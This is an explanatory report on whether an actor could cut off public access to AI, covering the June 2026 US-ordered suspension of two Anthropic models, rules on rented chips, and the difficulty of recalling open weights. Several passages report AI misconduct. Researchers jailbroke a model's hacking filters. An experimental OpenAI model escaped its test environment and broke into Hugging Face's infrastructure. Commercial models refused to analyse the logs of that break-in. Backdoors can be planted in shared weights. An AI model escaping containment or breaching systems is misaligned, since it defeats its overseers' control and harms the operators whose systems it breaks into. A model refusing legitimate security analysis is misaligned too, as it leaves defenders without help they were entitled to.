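# Can broad access to AI be taken away by an actor determined to control it?

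## What does it mean to take AI access away?

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can write, translate, answer questions, produce software and carry out a growing range of other computer tasks. Almost a billion people now use them in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many of those people reach AI through a website or an app, and whoever runs the service can block their access. Others have copied a model onto their own machines, where its developer can't shut it off. To take AI away from both groups, an actor would have to cut off whatever each needs to keep it running, which depends on how the technology works.

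### How a model is made and run

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network that loosely resembles a brain. To train the model, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Developers then adapt the model to particular uses through shorter, cheaper rounds of training called fine-tuning.

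Training a model produces a file. Running that file to get an answer is called inference, and it also needs chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Every request to the model requires new inference. Newer "reasoning" models use more of it because they work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

An actor who wants to take AI away has to deal with training and inference separately. Stopping training prevents better models from being built, but people can keep using the ones they have. To take those away, the actor has to stop inference on every machine where it could run.

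The size of a model's file largely determines how big a machine it needs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta offers for download. At two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need eleven chips, and the working memory for a very long text brings the number to twelve. Twelve H100s cost about $300,000 in early 2025, not including the servers to put them in. Storing each weight in one byte lowers the minimum to eight chips and about $200,000, though this compression can reduce quality somewhat. A model with eight billion weights runs on a personal computer.

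### Three ways to get AI

The simplest way to use AI is through a hosted model. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and sends back answers over the network, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The user needs a device, a connection and an account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists ways the provider can control use, including monitoring, rate limits, revoking a user's access and discontinuing the model, as with the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Providers can also block whole countries, and as Solaiman and colleagues point out, they can change the model behind an interface without notice, so a user may lose capability without knowing it. The market is also concentrated, with three providers accounting for roughly 88% of the API use in US enterprises' working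 products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an article by an employee of the AI company Reflection.

The alternative is an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. Someone without suitable hardware can rent chips from a cloud company and run the model there. The cloud company then replaces the developer as the party that can refuse access, but there are usually several such companies to choose from. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, notes that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the hosts. Many of their customers never handle the weights and buy answers much as they would from the developer, but if one host drops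 out, another can serve the identical model.

People can also run an open-weight model on a machine they own, whether a rack of data-centre chips or a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Owners still need electricity and working hardware, and larger models require someone who knows how to set them up. Solaiman and colleagues count the need for that skill as a real barrier. If the hosted services closed, many people would lose access to AI because they lack the skill to run a model themselves, even though the weights would still be freely available.

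| What the user needs | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented cloud chips | Open-weight model on own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider holds them | User or host holds a copy | User holds a copy |
| Chips | Provider's | Cloud company's | User's own |
| Power | Data centre's supply | Data centre's supply | User's own supply |
| Network | For every use | For every use | To obtain the file, then not at all |
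| Permission | Account, eligible country, provider's terms, law | Cloud account, model licence, law | Model licence, law |

People who run models on their own machines depend on the fewest other parties, but they are limited to smaller models. Larger ones can need hardware that few households own, such as twelve H100s. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that the gap between the models people can run at home and the largest ones is likely to widen. Greater intelligence has come from more compute, data and power, so AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. The essay argues that concentration of power could therefore be the "default path".

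### Access, development and provision

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean several things, only some of which concern access. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) separates concentration of development (who builds the leading models), provision (who runs them as a service) and control (who decides what the models do). Barnett saw development becoming concentrated and provision consolidating, while control remained spread over many users. A handful of firms might build every leading model while billions of people still directed them.

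A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that the three kinds of concentration form a dependency chain, because whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected this to happen during a takeoff, a period of very fast AI progress. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but its customers keep wide discretion over what they run because Amazon depends on the rent and could not use all the servers itself. Contracts and law might come to protect AI users as they protect people with bank accounts. Barnett also granted that a government could nationalise the industry, and said that observers would then have been mistaken about who was in control.

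Barnett was mainly addressing a different worry, that powerful AIs might all merge into a single agent with bad goals. On the withdrawal of access, the commenter has the stronger argument. Barnett relies on revenue, contracts and law to restrain those who could take access away, but an actor strong enough to be worth worrying about may be able to do without the revenue and rewrite the law. Users who hold neither the model weights nor the chips have control only as long as their host chooses to keep serving them.

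### Who might take it away

A consolidator, as the term is used here, is a state, alliance, company or faction that has gained dominance and tries to keep capable AI to itself and those it approves. It may have good motives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that developers should not publish the weights of the most advanced systems, because nobody can control what others do with them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that a world where one actor held all the dangerous capabilities would face less risk from misuse such as bioweapons. A government could withdraw AI for such reasons in good faith and still end up the only one holding it.

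A government acting on its own residents has the widest choice of means. It can order providers to close accounts, make it a crime to run certain models, and send police to enforce the order. It can also cut off electricity and telephone networks. Its authority ends at the border, so it cannot easily block access to hosts and model copies abroad unless it controls the connection to them. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, warns that AI could replace the people a regime once needed, producing states that do not answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier tyranny.

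Short of war, a state or alliance cannot search premises in other countries, but it can forbid its companies to serve foreigners or sell them chips. The effect depends on how much of the world's AI services and chips those companies supply. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. The targeted countries' own governments may protect local hosts and the hardware already there.

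A company or faction without lawful authority at first controls only the AI it physically holds. The leadership of an AI developer could close its own service in an afternoon, but it has no power to make a competitor do the same or to raid a customer's server room. Stead and Hobbs list hacking, AI systems with loyalties to particular people, and seizure by force among the ways an actor could suddenly gain the most advanced AI for itself. Seizing copies held by others would take the powers of a state. 80,000 Hours describes one way to get those powers in an invented scenario, where a company called Apex AI wins three of nine seats on a council that runs all US AI development, then steers the council's decisions through the AI systems it supplies.

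### Full and partial reversal

In this report, reversal means taking back access that people already have. It is full if they are left with no capable AI, and partial if they keep only AI that is weaker, smaller in scale or more expensive.

Partial reversal can take several forms. A laboratory that loses its cloud account but owns an eight-chip server can still use the same large model, though it can no longer run a thousand copies at once. A family whose hosted assistant shuts down may fall back on a small model on a laptop, which is a much larger drop in ability. In the invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the most advanced tools go to people with connections to the council or the big AI companies, while most citizens get limited consumer versions. Everyone still has AI, and many might not know that anything had changed.

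The same measure can also affect people very differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a popular download site removes a model, many casual users lose access to it, while motivated people can find a copy that someone else has kept. The removal may amount to a full reversal of access for casual users, but it is an inconvenience for motivated ones.

### The claim under test

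Supporters of broad access often argue that it both spreads benefits and prevents any single actor from entrenching itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names decentralised power as a benefit of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise write that open weights spread the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) refers to giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes the boldest claim, calling open-weight models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism".

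Some of the most vocal advocates of broad access to AI have money at stake. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in August 2026 on the danger of concentrating AI in a few companies. *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion column, points out that Meta makes its money from advertising and loses little by giving model weights away, and that Nvidia sells the hardware on which open models run. But 80,000 Hours, which sells neither chips nor models, also recommends sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and with several trusted bodies where it is not, so that nobody gets far ahead of everyone else.

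To test the claim one needs to know what it is meant to prevent. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration in three parts. AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power; the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely; and the disempowerment hardens into an order that sustains itself and that, in their words, "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The third part, structural entrenchment, is the one that concerns reversibility. (What cannot be reversed there is the concentration of power. Reversal of access is something the powerful do to everyone else, and it may be one of the ways they make their position permanent.)

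Stead and Hobbs describe several mechanisms of entrenchment, and broad access to AI would help against some more than others. It could weaken what they call entrenched superiority, where a country or company's lead in AI reinforces itself until rivals can no longer challenge it. Rivals with good models of their own have a chance of keeping up. Broad access also helps against technological dependency, where a society cannot do without one actor's systems because the alternatives have disappeared. It does much less about a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers, officials or workers. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting.

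Even for the mechanisms where access helps, the argument assumes that people will still have AI when someone tries to make their own power permanent. A consolidator that sees widespread AI as an obstacle has a strong reason to remove it first. If it can, broad access restrains it only while it is too weak to act or chooses not to, so the number of people using AI today is weak evidence of how safe anyone is. Hosted access is the easiest to take away because it depends on the provider's cooperation. Published weights are harder to take away, though people still need chips to run them. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that people have already downloaded.

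How much access has to survive depends on what people need it for. Activists who want to translate, write and organise under a hostile government may manage with one decent model on one laptop. A country trying to keep its economy and army level with a dominant rival needs something close to the best AI, running in large data centres. A partial reversal of access could therefore barely affect the activists but end the country's chance of keeping up.

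## How fast can access to hosted models be cut off?

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model from the next request, without having to find the user or their machine. Every request specifies a model and carries a login or an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The network address it comes from gives a rough idea of the country. The provider's software checks these details before any chip starts work on an answer. The provider can block a customer by canceling their key, block a country by refusing requests from its addresses, or withdraw a model from everyone by removing it from the list of models its servers will run.

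Withdrawing a model also affects people who have never opened an account. Many companies build a model into their software through the API, so staff may not know which model it uses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents may all send requests to a suspended model, especially if the software automatically adopts the newest one.

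Providers can also switch a user to a weaker model for a single request. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government cut off all users' access to a leading model by using the provider's control over its own servers.

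Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5 went on general release with filters meant to block hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of the filters (a "jailbreak"). According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

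Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. Fortune (2026) reported a different account from the White House adviser David Sacks, who said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

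Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Its status page carried a suspension notice by 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m. The argument had taken most of the day, but the shutdown took less than five hours after the legal order arrived. Customers who bought the models through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also lost access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS told them that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions.

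According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company needed a licence to serve any of them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

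Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Ten days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a chosen group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the group as more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after more than eighteen days, and the company said it would restore the model to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

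It is doubtful that the jailbreak justified the government's order. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Those are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response was out of line with what it described. A source familiar with the government's thinking answered that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. The models were taken offline before this dispute was settled.

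Fable 5 also came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

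### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under export law, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules usually apply when a firm ships a machine or sends a controlled file abroad. But under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens in the United States. That is why the order covered foreign nationals among Anthropic's own employees.

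The dispute is over what a user of a hosted model receives, since the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user is sent only answers. BIS had earlier advised that the regulations do not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Someone who reads a model's answers seems to be in much the same position as someone who rents computing capacity. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially not for ones that people reach only through an API, and called its legal ground "very shaky".

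The government could argue that some answers are themselves technology. If a model writes a foreign user a working attack on a banking system, something of military value has crossed the border, even if the weights stay in the country. That argument supports controlling particular answers, but it is a weak justification for an order that covered every request, including requests for help with a school essay.

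There is also a free-speech objection, since US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who pointed to the 1990s, when attempts to control the export of strong encryption software generally failed. The comparison is a weak guide to what would happen in practice, because people who had a copy of an encryption program could keep using and sharing it whatever the law was, while Fable's users had no copy, so a legally doubtful order was enough to stop them.

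Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open after the models came back.

### GPT-5.6 and Cursor

The order changed how OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 26 June that the company would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Altman did not object to safety testing, but he did object to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

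The public had never had GPT-5.6, so no one lost access to it. A consolidator would find it much easier to withhold a new model than to take back a released one, because withholding it doesn't anger customers or break software, and outsiders cannot easily tell what they are missing. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". If that practice lasted, the government could keep the public a model generation behind without ordering a shutdown.

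Companies also cut each other off without government involvement. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying it with models. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, citing Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated them. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

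OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would end access to its models, the most its contract provided for. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI models served about 5% of user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI about a resolution. Developers could get around the planned shutoff by using their own OpenAI keys inside Cursor or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Meanwhile, Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). One supplier can't easily deprive a customer of much while other suppliers want that customer's business.

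A provider can drop a customer at the government's request with far less publicity. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that some weeks before the June order, US officials had asked the company to end a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. The Washington Post reported that officials suspected that a South Korean telecommunications firm on Anthropic's list had ties to China.

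### Rented chips

In November 2026, the US government also moved to control the rented chips that many people use to run open-weight models, at least for large customers from certain countries.

BIS released the rule on 16 November, to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company from a restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers subsidiaries of their companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets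 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. A data centre in another country needs authorisation from BIS to start renting installed chips to a restricted company above the limit. Operators already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A restricted company can't avoid the rule by having an intermediary rent the chips and train or supply models for it. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre won't answer.

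The rule reverses earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on rented computing capacity. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule partly avoids this problem by attaching the condition to chips, which BIS already regulated, and BIS now claims authority over who may use them remotely. A court could still decide that Congress never gave it that power.

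The rule changes little for ordinary users. At twelve H100s per copy, a Chinese company could rent enough chips under the limit to run 62 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. It might rent more by using several unconnected data centres, since the limit applies to one centre or to several linked ones. The rule threatens access to computing on the scale needed to train a leading model. However, BIS could amend the regulation to lower the limit or add countries to the list, now that it has a system for asking cloud companies who their customers are.

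### What limited the cut-offs

Engineering did not slow any of these withdrawals much. Anthropic withdrew access in an evening when it faced criminal penalties. A contract set OpenAI's 76 days, and a regulation set the 90 days for data centres. An actor that could ignore contracts and write its own regulations would have no reason to wait, as long as the providers obeyed it.

Substitutes did the most to limit the disruption. People who lost Fable 5 could switch immediately to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and for many tasks they may hardly have noticed the difference. But they had these alternatives because the order named only two models from one company. Since three providers dominate API use by US enterprises, a handful of similar orders would reach most of that market. Businesses would then have to switch to foreign services or open-weight models, if they had prepared to do so.

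The courts were too slow to help. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved when Fable 5 returned in July. A court can sometimes suspend a government order within days, but a company has to be willing to ask. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering.

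Politics probably did more than law to keep the suspension short. The shutdown cost Anthropic money, and critics complained that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). That complaint matters to a government that fears losing its lead, but an actor consolidating control over AI with no close rival would have less reason to heed it.

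The order also did more harm at home by cutting off Americans along with foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners, and providers now have a reason to learn how. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls that establish the nationality of their AI users. With such checks, a government could withdraw a model from foreigners, or from any other group it could identify, without interrupting anyone else's service.

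## Can released or leaked model weights be recalled?

A developer can refuse requests from users of a hosted model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without sending the developer any requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

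Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer acting alone cannot recall released weights, but a consolidator with police powers could search for copies. Its chances of success would depend on how many copies there are, where people keep them, and whether one search could find many of them together.

### How copies spread

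Most developers publish weights on Hugging Face, a US company's website where anyone can download model files. In July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, copies reached other companies almost at once. By 27 July, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of the model, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese download site.

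Moonshot keeps some control over the largest of these hosts. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could refuse to sign, but smaller hosts and private users don't need such an agreement.

Users also fine-tune models for particular jobs or compress them to fit smaller machines. According to Hugging Face (2026), people have built more than 113,000 models from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these files hold only the changes and don't work without the original, but others contain a full set of weights. A search for exact copies of the original file would miss these versions because their contents differ.

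Developers can try to make copies traceable with a watermark in the text a model produces or a "fingerprint" that links modified versions to their source. Tse and colleagues report that both are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a working fingerprint identifies only a model that investigators can already examine, so they can't use it to find out who has a copy stored offline.

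People can also share weights without a central site. BitTorrent, a widely used file-sharing system, splits a file into pieces, and downloaders pass pieces on to each other. As long as a few participants hold all the pieces between them, the file stays available even if the person who first shared it goes offline.

File size affects how easily people can download and store a model's weights. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. That download takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second and fits on a two-terabyte drive. A model with 30 billion weights, also at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes, downloads in 20 minutes at the same speed, and fits on a cheap memory stick.

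Nobody knows how many people hold a copy of a given model, and download counts are a poor guide. Hugging Face says automated systems inflate the counts for small models. The median downloaded model has 406 million weights, about a twentieth as many as an eight-billion-weight model that can run on a personal computer. Millions of downloads may therefore include very few copies of the most capable models.

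### The LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to take back leaked weights involved Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered them on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the anonymous message board 4chan a week later. Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and Meta began sending takedown requests. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had shared a staff notice about one of the requests.

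In another of the requests, which GitHub published, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub on 20 March to remove llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights. By then the leak was more than two weeks old, and shawwn, the developer who posted the script, had given The Verge an interview about it on 6 March. The letter alleged that all or most of the project's forks (linked copies made by other GitHub users) infringed the same copyright, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories.

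The removal did not last. On 31 March shawwn filed a counter-notice disputing that the material infringed Meta's copyright. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored the project and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. Meta itself has since published most of its Llama models for download.

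Meta's letter took down hundreds of pages that helped people find and download the model, but it couldn't delete the weights from their disks or stop them from sharing the weights through BitTorrent. This is weak evidence about what a government could do, because Meta relied on a copyright claim that it never tested in court and soon had little reason to keep trying.

### Models that their makers withdrew

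Developers sometimes take down models they deliberately released. In June 2026, users of Nvidia's developer forum discussed how to prepare for restrictions on Hugging Face in a thread titled *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*. One user passed on a report that Microsoft had removed its FastContext model from Hugging Face and GitHub, and added that Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice was gone too.

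VibeVoice is still available even on Hugging Face. A user called mrfakename maintains a copy of the seven-billion-weight version under another account name. The same person contributes to an account called *backups*, which stores a companion file for VibeVoice and other developers' models, including a 685-billion-weight version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its profile reads "please don't delete this org, HF!" The account's copies protect users if a developer withdraws a model, but they would also disappear if Hugging Face closed the account.

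Repositories also become inaccessible when nobody is trying to suppress them. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 repositories and found that 95, about 0.2%, were inaccessible by the end of the study. Owners may only have renamed some of them, and the study did not look for copies elsewhere.

Withdrawing a model can still reduce its use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that closing the download page slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make the old version obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. Existing users then have a reason to delete the old one.

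### The odds that every copy disappears

A file that many people hold is hard to eliminate. If 1,000 people each have a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of losing it through a police raid, a failed disk or a decision to delete it, ten copies will survive on average. The chance that all 1,000 people lose their copies is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the losses being independent. Investigators who obtained a download site's records could get the account names and network addresses of hundreds of holders at once. The table compares the original case with three in which a single search finds many people.

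| What happens to the 1,000 copies | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder separately has a 99% chance of loss | 10 | 0.00004 |
| One search finds 900, and the other 100 each have a 99% chance of loss | 1 | 0.37 |
| One search finds 990, and the other 10 each have a 99% chance of loss | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| There is a 5% chance that one search finds all 1,000; otherwise the first row applies | 9.5 | 0.05 |

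In the last row, a 5% chance of a search that finds everyone makes total loss more than a thousand times as likely as in the first row. GitHub's removal of the llama-dl network is an example of dependent losses. The 403 repositories belonged to many users, but GitHub hosted them all and treated them as a single case. If an order to each website can remove everything there, a thousand copies on ten websites are closer to ten copies than to a thousand.

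Models with more holders are harder to eliminate. If 100,000 people each had a copy of a small model and a search destroyed 99.9% of the copies, about 100 would remain, and their holders could make more. If one person sent a 15-gigabyte model to another at 100 megabits per second, and everyone with a copy kept sending it to someone new, the number of copies would double every 20 minutes and pass 1,000 in under three and a half hours. With K3, the same growth would take about two weeks. These times assume that people can still use the network and find one another, and that their upload speeds match their download speeds, which is often untrue of home connections.

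### Dependence on Hugging Face

Many people who use open-weight models have never saved a copy outside the service they use, because they expect to download the model again when they need it. Most would download it from Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, compared with 52 on PyTorch Hub, another distribution site. According to NVIDIA, Hugging Face had more than 3 million by September 2026.

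Software adds to the dependence. Hugging Face's standard download library uses the company's own address by default, as noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out. Programs that request a model by name therefore look for it there unless someone has changed the setting. If the site closed, many programs would fail until their owners pointed them to another source, even if the models were available elsewhere.

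On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and not to require the use of its chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will still steer developers towards its products. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

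The department's questions are about competition, but the sale could also affect how the site responds to government pressure. Nvidia needs export licences to sell many of its chips abroad, so it would have more to lose than Hugging Face did by resisting an informal government request to remove a model. The purchase would not give the government new legal power over Hugging Face, which already has to obey US law.

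A central site is also an obvious target. An intruder that reached the stored weights could delete or alter many models at once. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Models behind commercial APIs refused to process the logs of the break-in because the logs contained attack code, so Hugging Face's security team investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

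Some users have started to build alternatives. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, a short post on a news aggregator, names two sites, HuggingBay and Llama Garden, that help people find model weights to download from one another. It gives no usage figures. Volunteers could not easily copy all 3 million models, but saving a few hundred would preserve much of what people use, since the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face in early 2026. Obscure models are the most likely to be lost, and about half the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each.

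### Finding, trusting and running a surviving copy

If the main sites closed, people with copies of the weights would have to advertise them for others to find them, and that would expose the holders. BitTorrent shows participants one another's network addresses, so an investigator could join a download and record the addresses of people sharing the file. Holders who stay off the network are harder to find, but they can only pass the model on by handing it to people they trust.

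The next problem is whether a copy is genuine. Older file formats for model weights can contain hidden programs that run when a user opens the file, and *Models Are Codes* studied such attacks on public sites. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this danger by storing only numbers, but the numbers themselves can be harmful. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass between many people, any of whom could add a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A consolidator could publish many sabotaged copies, which would make people wary of genuine ones too.

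Users can check a file against its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one number in the file changes. They need a reliable record of the original hash, which is why one user on the Nvidia forum suggested archiving Hugging Face's model pages now. Hashes help less with modified versions, whose contents are supposed to differ from the original. People with ordinary computers often rely on versions compressed by volunteers, for which the original developer never published a hash.

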